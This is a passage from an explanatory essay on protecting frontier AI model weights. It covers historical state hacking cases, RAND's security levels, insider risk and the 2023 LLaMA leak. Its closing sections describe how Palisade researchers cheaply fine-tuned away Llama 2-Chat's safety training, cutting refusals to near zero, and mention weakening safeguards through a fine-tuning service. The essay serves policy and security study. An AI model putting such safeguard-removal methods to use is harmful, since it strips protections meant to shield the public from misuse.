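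Defenders of openness also ask what a published model lets people do that they couldn't do before. On AXRP, Ladish described a Stanford policy paper that calls this the marginal risk. If somebody can find dangerous information on Google in five seconds, getting it from a model in two makes no real difference. Ladish thought this was the right test for misuse, but he complained that the paper left out the question he considered most important, whether releasing the weights of ever stronger models would hasten AI that can improve itself or act without human control. Neither a test based on present harms nor intuition about future harms can answer that question.

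Security may concentrate power even if nobody intends it to. Ladish argued that fewer AI projects would mean fewer places to attack, and wondered whether the answer might involve partial nationalisation. He knew of no other route to SL5, but he was "quite worried" about a government having a monopoly on one of the most powerful technologies ever, because governments have abused such power before. He wanted ways to hold the government to account but didn't describe any. In his 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Karnofsky said that governments should arguably treat all AI models as top secret, and that people with good values should control more of the powerful systems. Critics of secrecy would ask who decides which people have good values.

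A lab can protect its weights without hiding everything else. Brundage sees large benefits in some open models, wants the strictest protection for only a few systems, and wants companies to publish what they learn about security. A lab can also give selected outsiders access. Anthropic's 2026 policy provides for expert reviewers to see its risk reports with few or no redactions and to review them publicly. But the company picks the reviewers, and it made the review compulsory only for models more capable than those it had at the time. Outside review is a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody outside a lab will check its claims, but it does much less for an independent researcher whom no lab has invited, or for someone who objects to a few companies having so much power.

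### The questions of fact

Some of this disagreement is about values, such as how much central control people will accept in return for safety, but much of it is about facts.

People disagree about whether the most capable states can always break into a lab. If those states can copy any model they want within weeks, whatever the lab does, then the effort now spent on defences should go to treaties and deterrence. But if good defences would delay a state by a year, or create a real chance of it getting caught, then even imperfect security is very valuable. A company that held out for a long time against a determined attacker would be good evidence that defences can work.

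The two sides also disagree about what would happen if weights leaked. Supporters of open models expect thousands of people to find faults and useful applications, while a few do slightly more harm than they could with a search engine. People who issued the warnings expect something similar from weak models, but a catastrophe once models are strong enough. Harmless leaks of weak models are therefore consistent with both views, and are evidence only against people who predicted serious harm from models that weak.

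It is also unclear whether warnings change what labs do. If Ladish was right about incentives, labs will adopt only as much security as pays for itself, regardless of warnings. Karnofsky partly contradicts this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thinks the old policy made Anthropic build up its security team faster and put more effort into protecting weights. But the company gave up its implied commitment to pause when it saw no affordable way to stop state attackers.

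Finally, nobody knows what share of AI capabilities spreads by theft. A rival can catch up by reading papers, hiring staff, copying a model's outputs, working things out independently or stealing the weights. The more it can do legally, the less a lab gains from tighter security. Estimating the share would require cases in which a rival caught up and investigators could establish how, but a competent thief would try to disguise the theft as one of the other methods.

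## What past state hacking shows about AI labs

Nobody could test in 2022 whether a lab would withstand hacking by a state, so people who doubted it argued from history. Ladish supplied most of the examples. Zabel and Muehlhauser had predicted in 2019 that AI projects would face sophisticated attacks, and Karnofsky wrote on Cold Takes that data and code are generally extremely hard to protect from a well-resourced espionage effort, but neither text includes an example of a past breach.

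Ladish and Heim named five cases in their essay. They mentioned the Manhattan Project in passing, presumably because of Soviet spying, and took the theft of drone designs from Muehlhauser's list. They chose the other three (the Pegasus phone spyware, Twitter and Nvidia) to show that attacks range from highly technical to simple deception. In his 2024 talk, Ladish kept Pegasus and Nvidia and added the F-35 fighter and a theft of US government personnel records. He wanted to show what happens when a motivated state targets something its owner has strong reasons to protect.

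| Target | Who attacked | What they got | Defences at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, 1940s | Soviet intelligence, through people on the project | Designs for the atomic bomb | Guarded sites, censored mail, vetted staff |
| F-35 fighter, from 2007 | Chinese hackers | Data on design and electronics | Stronger for the most secret data than for suppliers |
| US drone makers, 2011 to 2013 | Chinese hackers | Designs and other drone technology | Those of defence contractors, large and small |
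| US Office of Personnel Management, 2014 to 2015 | Hackers based in China | Records on about 22 million people, and many fingerprints | Poor, despite years of warnings |
| iPhones of activists and others (Pegasus) | Governments, using software from the Israeli company NSO Group | Messages, files and live recordings | Fairly secure consumer phones |
| Twitter, 2020 | Probably teenagers | Control of famous people's accounts | Weak against deception of staff |
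| Nvidia, 2022 | Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers | Source code, chip information and 71,000 staff logins | Weak against deception of staff |

A case is good evidence about AI labs if the attacker was a state, the victim was at least as well defended as a lab, and the stolen material was something like a file of model weights. The F-35 case comes closest to meeting all three conditions, and most of the others fail at least one.

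### Twitter and Nvidia

In 2020, hackers took over the Twitter accounts of Elon Musk, Bill Gates and others and used them to advertise a Bitcoin scam. They got into Twitter's internal tools by tricking a few employees into giving up their logins. A Florida teenager later pleaded guilty. Lapsus$ also used deception to get into Nvidia, then found ways to move through the network. Ladish pointed out that the group needed no zero-days or advanced tools. In 2023 a London jury found that two teenagers had taken part in the group's attacks.

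Neither was a state operation, but both can still support an argument about states, because a company that teenagers can break into is presumably open to an intelligence service too. That argument applies to any lab whose defences resembled Twitter's until the lab fixes the weakness, which is fairly cheap to do. RAND notes that slightly more advanced deception can defeat the most common login codes, while hardware security keys resist it, and it places such keys at SL2, the second-lowest of its five levels.

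### What states took, and from whom

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) keeps files on US federal employees, including security clearance applications. Ladish explained that the applications ask about debts, romantic relationships and foreign contacts, which a blackmailer could use. His figure of 22 million records is close to the 21.5 million stolen Social Security numbers cited in *Entries Tagged "data breaches"*, a page on the security writer Bruce Schneier's blog.

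The CIA kept its own staff out of this database, but some of its officers pose as diplomats abroad. Ladish said that China could identify them by looking for diplomats whose files were missing, and that the US had to withdraw officers from posts around the world. The Washington Post reported in 2015 only that the CIA had pulled officers from the embassy in Beijing as a precaution.

OPM was poorly defended. The attackers got in with a login stolen from a subcontractor, according to RAND. The House Oversight Committee concluded in 2016 that basic security controls and faster use of better tools could have delayed or perhaps prevented the theft. The case is therefore weak evidence about well-defended organisations. But a lab with two part-time security staff, as Ladish remembered Anthropic in 2022, probably had more in common with OPM than with an intelligence agency.

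The evidence on drones is less clear. Ladish and Heim quoted Muehlhauser's list as saying that Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 American drone companies and stole designs. A New York Times report, reposted by Innovation Toronto as *Hacking U.S. Secrets, China Pushes Drones*, says a Shanghai group called Comment Crew targeted at least 20 foreign defence contractors over almost two years. The security company FireEye, which monitored the attacks, called it the largest campaign it had seen against drone technology. The two counts may cover different campaigns. Both are counts of companies targeted, and the hackers may not have stolen from all of them.

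China was soon selling drones that looked like the American Predator for less than a million dollars each, according to Truthdig's *Hacking of U.S. Exposes China's Plan to Manufacture Drones*. The resemblance suggests that the stolen designs were useful, though an engineer can also learn a lot from photographs.

The F-35 is the writers' best example. Ladish says its intellectual property alone had cost more than $50 billion, and the US government badly wanted to protect it. But many companies shared the work, and Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure ones and moved on from there. *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022), by the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the breach to 2007. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in an American court to a separate, years-long conspiracy to steal data on military aircraft from US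 contractors.

Ladish said that the government was unable to protect the plane. In the Wall Street Journal's more mixed 2009 account, the intruders copied several terabytes of data on the design and electronics but could not reach the most sensitive material, which was on computers with no internet connection. A state therefore got past the defences of a large, valuable and complicated project, though apparently not the strictest ones. A lab that serves its model to customers keeps its most valuable file, the model's weights, on internet-connected computers like those the intruders breached.

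Pegasus, by contrast, shows how technically skilled attackers can be. One earlier kind of phone attack worked only if the victim tapped a link. With the version Ladish described, the attacker only had to send a message, which the phone processed and then deleted. The phone could then record its owner's conversations and forward their messages. RAND says this let all of NSO's clients into any iPhone in the world for years. Governments without much hacking talent could buy it, so a lab can't assume that only three or four countries are dangerous.

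But the victims included activists with no security team. A better comparison for a lab is Operation Triangulation, one of RAND's examples, in which attackers used four zero-days to spy on the iPhones of employees at Kaspersky, a Russian security company. Its staff presumably knew more about such attacks than almost anyone. Even so, spying on a phone yields messages and perhaps passwords, and an attacker who wants the weights still has to get from the phone to the servers.

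### Three cases the writers could have used

Ladish and Heim did not mention SolarWinds or the 2010 breach of Google, and neither breach is among the main examples in Ladish's talk. Both are stronger examples than the Twitter and Nvidia hacks, because the attackers worked for states or appeared to, and the victims included companies with large security teams.

SolarWinds makes software that businesses use to manage their networks. In *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an 80,000 Hours interview, Nevo, who led RAND's study, explained how Russia's foreign intelligence service used the company to hack its customers. The hackers broke into the system that assembles SolarWinds' programs and added a hidden way into customers' networks to the company's updates. About 18,000 organisations installed the updates. The hackers then chose the ones that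 interested them and worked manually inside each, copying emails and documents. Nevo said they did this to more than 200 organisations, including Microsoft, Cisco and the Pentagon. The White House's count in February 2021 was lower, at nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

The Russian hackers had about 14 months before FireEye, one of the victims, noticed something odd. Nevo added that Chinese hackers were using a different SolarWinds flaw to get into government agencies at the same time. Nobody outside the investigations knows exactly what either group took, and getting into part of an organisation's network does not give hackers access to everything the organisation owns. Nevo warned against assuming that the Russians could read every Pentagon document.

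Google announced in January 2010 that hackers in China had stolen some of its intellectual property. RAND traces the break-in to targeted phishing and includes Google among organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. Google later rebuilt its internal network to stop trusting computers simply because they were in the office. DasSarma described the same approach at Anthropic in 2022, so at least one lab had already learned a lesson from the case.

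In 2023 a Chinese group obtained a secret key belonging to Microsoft. The group used it to forge proof of identity and get into email accounts at dozens of organisations, according to RAND. The US government's Cyber Safety Review Board blamed a "cascade of security failures" at Microsoft and judged that the company could have prevented the intrusion.

Investigators typically reach judgements like that one. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that every specific attack is preventable, and that the difficulty is the number of possible attacks. A single mistake looks decisive in hindsight, but a defender has to avoid all such mistakes at once. He also cautioned against fatalism, saying that there is "very much such a thing as better security" and that each improvement reduces the number of attackers who can succeed. He thought more layers of defence would have helped a lot against the SolarWinds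 hackers, who had to do something difficult at every step.

An AI lab may be easier to attack than the companies in these cases. Ladish thought that a lab's problems were mostly those of any large technology company, but Nevo called machine-learning infrastructure "shockingly insecure". He said that outsiders usually don't audit the built-in software on AI chips, and that some widely used tools carry warnings in their documentation against running them where security matters. According to RAND, someone slipped a malicious component into a test version of PyTorch, a standard toolkit for building models, and used it to take sensitive data from infected machines.

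### Documents and very large files

Spies in the best-known cases mostly stole documents, emails and source code, which are much smaller than a frontier model. RAND treats the size of the weights as an advantage for the defender. But in 2018 Chinese government hackers took 614 gigabytes about Sea Dragon, a secret missile project, from a US Navy contractor, according to a Washington Post story summarised in PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. GPT-3 would fill about 350 gigabytes. The F-35 thieves took several terabytes, which is in the range that RAND estimates for GPT-4.

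So the size of the data alone did not protect anybody. However, the contractor had put the Sea Dragon files on an unclassified network, and there is no sign that it limited how much data could leave. Size helps only if the defender measures the traffic and someone acts on the result. At the limit of one megabyte per second imagined earlier, removing 614 gigabytes would take about a week, and a thief who went unnoticed for 14 months, as the SolarWinds hackers did, could remove roughly 37 terabytes. But the thief would have to share the connection with customers, and filling it for months would be conspicuous. The limit gives a lab more time to detect a theft, but these cases suggest that detection often takes longer than a lab would like.

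A thief may also need to steal something small before taking the weights. RAND says many experts consider it infeasible to leak whole weights by measuring a computer's electricity use or sound, but the same method can reveal the key that decrypts them. Past thefts of small amounts of data are therefore also evidence about the early steps of stealing weights.

A thief who steals documents also still has to build what they describe, which makes the historical cases look less serious than a weight theft would be. Soviet spies had detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union still had to build reactors and make the plutonium, and it did not test its own bomb until August 1949. China had to manufacture its fighters and drones. Someone who copies a model's weights already has the finished product and needs only chips to run it.

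### People on the inside

Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, physicists who worked on the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union information about the atomic bomb because they believed the Soviets should have it. The project's guards and censors could do little about two men with legitimate access and a political motive. The case is a poor precedent for computer hacking, but it is probably the most relevant one in the essay to the risk from a lab's own staff.

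States continued to recruit insiders after they learned to hack. CSIS lists insiders alongside computer break-ins, including Noshir Gowadia, an American who designed a stealthy exhaust nozzle for Chinese cruise missiles. He received at least $110,000, which is very little compared with the price of a frontier model. RAND's examples include Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who said he spied purely for money, and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba inside US intelligence for well over a decade. Cuba recruited her through her objections to American policy in Central America.

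Recruiters can hide whom they work for. RAND points out that they can invent a cause to suit the employee, such as a plan to slow AI down for someone who thinks it is advancing too fast. AI labs employ many people with strong views about AI, some of whom joined because of those views, so the labs may be unusually exposed to this approach.

Nevo calculated that if 50 employees can read the weights and the lab is 98 per cent sure of each one, the chance that none of them leaks the file is about 36 per cent (0.98 to the power of 50). With ten such employees it would be about 82 per cent. The 98 per cent is his illustration, and the calculation assumes that each person's loyalty is independent of the others'. But it shows why reducing the number of people with access can matter more than vetting them slightly better. The Manhattan Project employed well over 100,000 people, though few of them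 knew what they were making. A lab needs to give far fewer people full access to its weights, which is an advantage over most of the historical victims.

### Attacks that never become public

Even a list of only good cases would leave out failed attacks, which makes states look more successful than they are. It would also leave out undetected thefts, which makes states look less active than they are.

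A list of publicly known breaches reveals little about how likely an attack is to succeed. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that states attack well-defended targets 200 times in a decade and succeed 90 per cent of the time. If they instead attacked 2,000 times and succeeded 9 per cent of the time, there would still be 180 successful thefts. If one theft in 20 became public, people would read about nine breaches in either case. A lab's prospects would be very different in the two cases, but nobody could work out from the nine breaches which case was real.

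A lab might still be breached despite the low success rate. In the second world, if a lab faced 20 independent attacks, there would be about an 85 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. The true figure could be lower, because real attacks are not independent and a failed one may alert the defenders. But a frontier lab is one of a handful of places that have what the attacker wants, so it should expect repeated attempts.

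Ladish tried to correct for secrecy by comparing leaked NSA target lists with publicly known break-ins, and concluded that most state attacks are never detected. That could explain why targets on the lists had no known break-in, but the agency may also have never attacked some of them, or attacked and failed. Measuring how often it succeeded would require a record of results as well as a list of targets.

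RAND has somewhat better evidence. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. These experts had access to secret information that Ladish lacked, but readers can't check their claims, and people who investigate break-ins mostly see the cases where one happened. An earlier RAND study of zero-days found that a median of five years passed between when someone who meant to exploit a flaw discovered it and when an outsider detected it.

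The public record also keeps growing. Anyone who judged China's reach in 2022 from published cases alone would have missed Salt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign against telephone networks. Few people outside government had heard of it even when Ladish gave his talk in February 2024. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Cyber Threat Snapshot* (2025), it targeted 80 countries and potentially gained access to data from nearly every American.

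The resources states put into hacking are another source of evidence. RAND cites reports that US spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, and that North Korea may spend $400 million to $800 million a year. It infers from an FBI director's testimony that China has more than 175,000 hackers. Chinese law also requires researchers to report software flaws to the government before they tell the company responsible, which gives the state a steady supply of zero-days. These figures avoid selection bias because they don't depend on who got caught. But they are rough and measure effort, so they are much stronger evidence that states could mount serious attacks on labs than of how many attacks would succeed.

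### RAND's catalogue of real attacks

Ladish and Heim supported their argument with a few stories, and RAND's 2024 study made the same argument more systematically. The study listed 38 ways someone might steal weights, in nine categories from ordinary phishing to bribery and military force, and then looked for evidence that each had worked somewhere.

RAND included a method only if there was evidence of a successful real-world attack, most of the experts who commented called the method new but likely, or several experts testified to attacks that were not public. This rule partly addresses the secrecy problem, because a method can be included without a publicly known attack, but it also means that some entries are not based on an actual theft. For attacks specific to AI, RAND acknowledges that real examples are scarce, and it relies partly on demonstrations by researchers. Its example of an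 armed break-in is a robbery at a Chicago data centre, where the thieves wanted the equipment.

The catalogue provides evidence that state hackers have used the more exotic methods that a lab manager reading the 2022 essay might think exist only in films. For example, RAND cites a report on 17 malicious programs, found over 15 years, that used USB devices to get into networks with no internet connection. All were suspected state work. One of RAND's experts said that classified networks accidentally communicate with the internet about 300 times a year. Isolating a network therefore doesn't guarantee its security, even if the F-35's most sensitive files stayed safe.

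RAND then asked experts to score from 1 to 5 how feasible each method was for each class of attacker. Eight methods were probably out of reach for criminals and insiders but feasible for states. A company could therefore stop every criminal and insider and still have no protection against those eight methods.

However, RAND told its experts to imagine an average technology company with only SL1 security when they scored the methods, except where a method was aimed at a particular defence. A method also counted as successful if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if several more steps remained. A high score therefore means that a state could probably use the method against a company with basic protection, but it doesn't necessarily show that the state could steal the weights of a lab at SL3 or SL4.

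The researchers also discarded expert opinions that known cases contradicted, such as a claim that a class of attacker could not use a method it had used. That was sensible, but its main effect was probably to raise the scores, because past cases can prove that an attack is possible but not that it is impossible.

The catalogue is good evidence that labs must defend against many kinds of attack, because stopping one kind well doesn't make up for neglecting another. Like the shorter lists, it records whether a method has ever worked but not how often it fails. That gap hardly matters for labs as they were in 2022, since their known defences were close to the ones RAND's experts had in mind, but it matters a lot for deciding whether a lab that spent heavily on security would be wasting its money.

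### Secrets that lasted

RAND's list of attacks includes some of the best evidence that organisations can keep secrets. Researchers at IBM discovered differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of breaking ciphers, by 1974, and found that the NSA already knew about it. Outsiders did not publish it until the late 1980s. The CIA and German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to dozens of countries, and read its customers' messages for decades. Customers kept buying the machines even though some people suspected this.

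These cases are subject to selection bias too. People learn of a secret only after it gets out, so the best-kept secrets are missing from the record, just as the best-hidden thefts are. A foreign spy service may also have known about differential cryptanalysis all along and kept quiet.

Small secrets that computers use constantly have a more mixed security record. Brundage cited the keys behind secure websites as a success, and most owners do protect these keys. But in 2011 hackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that vouched for websites' identities, and issued false certificates that exposed the Google accounts of hundreds of thousands of Iranians. The Microsoft key that the Chinese group stole was also small, valuable and supposedly well guarded.

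IBM's and the NSA's secret was an idea that a few trusted people could keep in their heads or in a safe, and nobody had to sell access to it. A lab could come closer to those conditions by keeping an unreleased model's weights on the kind of isolated network that RAND lists for SL5. That would protect the weights during the months when a careful lab tests the model, but not after it starts selling access.

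## What the 2023 LLaMA leak showed

In March 2023, somebody posted the weights of LLaMA, Meta's new family of language models, where anyone could download them. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Nobody had to hack Meta to get the weights, because the company had already given copies to many researchers.

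### How the weights got out

Meta announced the LLaMA models on 24 February 2023. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), they came in four sizes, with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. Meta wanted to help researchers who couldn't afford to train such models, so that more people could study problems like bias and false statements. Researchers in universities, governments, civil society and industry could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case. The licence prohibited commercial use.

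Successful applicants downloaded the weights to their own machines, so Meta had to trust them not to share the files. At two bytes per weight, the smallest model takes up about 14 gigabytes and the largest about 130, much less than GPT-3's 350.

On 3 March, a week after the announcement, a BitTorrent download link appeared on 4chan, an anonymous message board. People who download a file through BitTorrent also pass pieces of it to others, so there is no central server to shut down. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* reported that someone proposed adding the link to Meta's page on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

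Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" but defended how the company had shared the models. Meta also sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on GitHub went offline after the company complained of copyright infringement. Guzman (2023) reported in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate* that Meta said it would not give up its open research practices.

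Ladish later told AXRP that the leak was "pretty predictable" once thousands of researchers had access, and that Meta probably knew this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor took the same view in *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, a blog post from the week of the leak. Nevo's calculation for a lab's staff shows why a leak was likely. If, to use invented numbers, 2,000 people had copies and each had a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them, the chance of no leak would be only about 14 per cent.

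In a comment under the post, one of the two suggested as a motive that many people in technology think it unjust for companies to hoard these models, and that many were also annoyed at not getting to play with them. A lab that keeps its weights in-house gives far fewer people the chance to leak them, but some of its staff may hold the same opinions.

### What people built

The original LLaMA was trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions or hold a conversation. People quickly added both abilities through fine-tuning, which means training a finished model a bit more on a small set of examples. A Google researcher listed the main developments in an internal memo, which also leaked and which SemiAnalysis published in May as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. The table draws on that list but corrects Vicuna's date using its developers' announcement.

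| Date in 2023 | What happened | Reported cost of fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 12 March | Artem Andreenko runs LLaMA on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card, but too slowly for practical use | None needed |
| 13 March | Stanford researchers announce Alpaca | Under $600, including data |
| 18 March | Georgi Gerganov runs LLaMA on a MacBook at a practical speed | None needed |
| 25 March | The company Nomic releases GPT4All | $100 |
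| 28 March | The chip company Cerebras releases open models that it trained from scratch, without LLaMA | Does not apply |
| 30 March | Researchers from several universities release Vicuna | About $300 |
| 3 April | Berkeley researchers release Koala | $100 |

The versions for small computers stored each weight less precisely. Using half a byte per weight instead of two shrinks the smallest LLaMA from 14 gigabytes to about 3.5. The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) reported that a variant of Alpaca could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi with 4 gigabytes of memory. The programmer Simon Willison described the smallest LLaMA as "glacially" slow on such a machine. 80,000 Hours had suggested in 2022 that models like these might run on an ordinary laptop, which proved correct for the smaller ones.

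Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) made Alpaca by fine-tuning the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. They paid OpenAI less than $500 to generate the examples with its model text-davinci-003, and the fine-tuning took three hours and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison on short tasks such as writing emails, the five student authors preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and text-davinci-003's 89 times. However, Alpaca got the capital of Tanzania wrong, and Taori and colleagues said that their comparison might be limited in scale and diversity.

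The Vicuna team trained its model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reported that the model scored 92 per cent of ChatGPT's total on 80 questions, with GPT-4 as the judge. The team called the test "fun and non-scientific". Vicuna was poor at mathematics and reasoning, and GPT-4 was not very good at grading answers on mathematics or code.

These scores are too rough to show that a model made for a few hundred dollars could match ChatGPT, but the computing time supports Karnofsky's point that whoever has the weights can skip the training run. Meta used 135,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) to train the LLaMA model that Vicuna was built on. Fine-tuning it into Vicuna took eight chips one day, or 192 GPU-hours, about 1/700 as much. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of Alpaca's developers, told the Stanford Daily that much of Alpaca's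 performance probably came from LLaMA.

Alpaca, however, was not really a product of the leak. Stanford had Meta's approval to use LLaMA, according to VentureBeat's *Meta reportedly making LLaMA commercially available despite lawmaker inquiries*, and its researchers asked Meta for guidance before releasing their own weights. Alpaca and Vicuna were also trained on text from OpenAI's models, a form of distillation. A thief with only LLaMA would have had to find good training examples elsewhere.

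The leak mattered more to people Meta had not approved. The Google researcher wrote that much of the new work used the leaked weights, and that training and experimentation now took only "one person, an evening, and a beefy laptop". The researcher called Meta "the one clear winner" because outsiders were improving its technology for free. SemiAnalysis published the memo but said it disagreed.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

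On 6 June, US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They accepted that open models can help researchers find and fix flaws, and can stop a few companies from dominating AI. But they wrote that Meta "should have known" LLaMA would spread widely, and that the company seemed to have released the model without any meaningful assessment of the risks.

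One of their examples was a request for a note pretending to be from someone's son who needs money. They said ChatGPT would refuse to write it but LLaMA would comply. That is a fair criticism of Meta's decision to distribute LLaMA, which had almost no safeguards, but it has little to do with the leak, because an approved researcher would have got the same answer.

The senators asked nine questions and wanted answers by 15 June. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and what it had done to stop the model from spreading. They also asked whether Meta had considered letting researchers use LLaMA on the company's own servers. That would have prevented this kind of leak, but it would also have limited some research. In the comments under *The LLaMA is out of the bag*, a co-author argued that outsiders need the weights to study questions such as whether a model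 builds an internal picture of the world.

Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science, according to VentureBeat's *Senate letter to Meta on LLaMA leak is a threat*. Meta does not appear to have published a reply. About a week later, journalists reported that Meta was working on a successor to LLaMA that businesses could use.

On 18 July, Meta (2023) released the weights of Llama 2, a better model than LLaMA, free for research and commercial use. Two senators had written to the company six weeks earlier to ask why it had let LLaMA's weights leak. Their letter may have influenced Meta's work to make Llama 2 refuse harmful requests, but it did not persuade the company to keep its weights private.

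### How Palisade removed the safeguards

Ladish told AXRP that when Llama 2 came out, his group, Palisade Research, had been planning to test whether it could cheaply reverse Alpaca's safety training. Llama 2 was a much better test, because Meta had put a lot of effort into making Llama 2-Chat, the conversational version, safe. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on the models, describes three stages of safety training. Meta trained the model on examples of safe answers, rewarded it for answers that scored well on safety, and then trained it on answers it had produced when instructed to be safe. Meta hired more than 350 people for the first stage.

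Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023), in *BadLlama*, undid this training in the 13-billion-weight model for less than $200. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, did the same to the largest version, also for less than $200. Both teams measured how often each model refused harmful requests and checked that the altered models had not lost their general abilities.

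| Test | Meta's version | Palisade's version |
|---|---|---|
| 13B model: refusals on 520 harmful requests | 99% | 2% |
| 70B model: refusals on 783 harmful requests | 95% | 0.6% |
| 70B model: score on MMLU, an exam in many subjects | 62% | 63% |
| 70B model: score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense | 82% | 83% |

A program produced the counts in the first row by searching for phrases such as "I cannot". Gade and colleagues thought the 520 requests were repetitive, with 24 of them asking how to build a bomb in slightly different words. So they wrote the set of 783, which covers seven kinds of misuse, including cybercrime, harassment and misinformation. Three contractors judged whether the 13B models had refused, without knowing which model had written each answer, and disagreed on only 3 per cent of cases. The altered 13B model complied with about 99.5 per cent of requests in most categories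 and 90 per cent of those for hate speech.

A model can also agree to help and then give a useless answer, so another rater scored the 13B models' answers for helpfulness. The altered model's answers were on average between moderately and very helpful. But a rater can't easily tell from reading a plan for a crime whether it would work, so the experiments measure a model's willingness to help much better than the danger it poses. Ladish said on AXRP that the altered model would answer anything but was "just not that smart", so it was unhelpful for many things.

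Gade and colleagues estimated that the computing for the original 13B model cost Meta about $553,000, more than 2,700 times what they spent altering it. They kept their weights, training data and methods private, but a developer had already published an "uncensored" Llama 2 model, which refused only 13 per cent of the 520 requests.

The cost of removing a model's safety training kept falling. *Badllama 3* (2024) reports doing it for less than $2.50 on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's next generation of models. *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap*, from the safety research group FAR.AI, found that safeguards on models with public weights were still easy to bypass, and that larger models have more dangerous capabilities once the safeguards are gone.

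### What the warners got right

Lermen and colleagues wrote that a developer who publishes weights "cannot recall" a model that later proves dangerous. LLaMA is good evidence for this. Stanford could end access to its online demo of Alpaca by taking it down, which it did partly because the demo's content filters were inadequate. Meta could get a copy removed from GitHub, but it could not remove the copies on people's own computers. A stolen model would be just as hard to recall, even if the thief never shared it.

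The leak provided almost no evidence that a model's safeguards stop working once outsiders have its weights. LLaMA had no refusal training to remove. Its only real protections were the application process and the licence, which did stop working once the file was public. Palisade's work on Llama 2 is better evidence. Anyone could get that model from Meta legally, but how a person obtained the weights doesn't matter for this question, so the result should apply equally to a thief.

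In his 2024 talk, Ladish said that most plans for handling dangerous AI need a careful developer, and that people willing to steal a model would probably be less careful. On AXRP he added that a thief in a race would be tempted to remove any safeguards that made the model less capable. This is plausible, but BadLlama tested only the removal of refusals. It did not test whether someone could as easily change the deeper aims of a much more capable model, and Ladish himself doubted that fine-tuning would be enough to align such a model.

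Keeping the weights private doesn't fully protect refusal training either. Lermen and colleagues cite work by Xiangyu Qi and others, who weakened the safety training of an OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, without having its weights. But OpenAI can monitor that service or shut it down, which it couldn't do with stolen weights. Qi's group also found that training on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards, which supports the worry that a thief could weaken them unintentionally.

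### What the critics got right

Right after the leak, Ladish tweeted, "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts" (quoted in The Verge's *Meta’s powerful AI language model has leaked online*, 2023). Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that LLaMA was in "the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the public but open to anyone malicious who looked for it.

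Narayanan and Kapoor were sceptical. They wrote that slightly weaker models had been public for years, and that apart from one research study they knew of no documented case of malicious use. They argued that disinformation campaigns were not limited by the cost of producing lies, and that the hard part for spammers was probably finding the few people who would fall for a scam, not writing the emails. They proposed that people rethink the risk if reports of malicious use were still "conspicuously absent" after a few months.

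In their letter three months later, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley had strong reason to cite harmful uses of LLaMA, but the only actual misuse they named was by people who used it to write Tinder profiles and automate their chats. They also mentioned the withdrawn Alpaca demo. Their examples of fraud, malware and phishing involved ChatGPT, whose weights had not leaked. This counts against Ladish's prediction, at least for those first months, and supports the critics' suspicion that the leak gave criminals little they didn't already have.

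It is weaker evidence that no harm occurred. A phishing email doesn't identify the model that wrote it. When a colleague asked whether malicious use might be harder to detect than harmless use, one of the two critics replied that software can recognise AI-written text fairly well in bulk. But such software wouldn't necessarily show whether the text came from LLaMA or ChatGPT, so it couldn't measure what the leak had added.

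The senators did have one example of serious harm from published weights. People had used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, to make pornographic fakes of real women. Those fakes were hard to get elsewhere, but LLaMA produced text, and people who wanted misleading text already had other ways to get it.

The benefits were easier to see. Within six weeks, people had made LLaMA cheaper to run and adapt, and university groups had working chatbots they could examine. But the leak didn't cause all of this, since Stanford had permission to use LLaMA and Cerebras didn't use it at all.

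### Why the leak says little about espionage

Meta had chosen to share copies of LLaMA's weights outside the company, and one recipient apparently broke the terms. The leak is informative about sharing weights with thousands of people, but it is almost no evidence about whether a well-defended lab can keep out a state. Even SL2 on RAND's scale calls for keeping the weights off laptops, and Meta could not have met that standard while letting researchers download the files.

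A state would also use a stolen model differently from the many people who got LLaMA through the leak. Most of them had little computing power, and Meta knew about the leak within days. A state that stole a frontier model would probably keep the theft secret and could run the model on many chips. Whether the public misused LLaMA is therefore a poor guide to what a foreign intelligence service would do with a stolen model.

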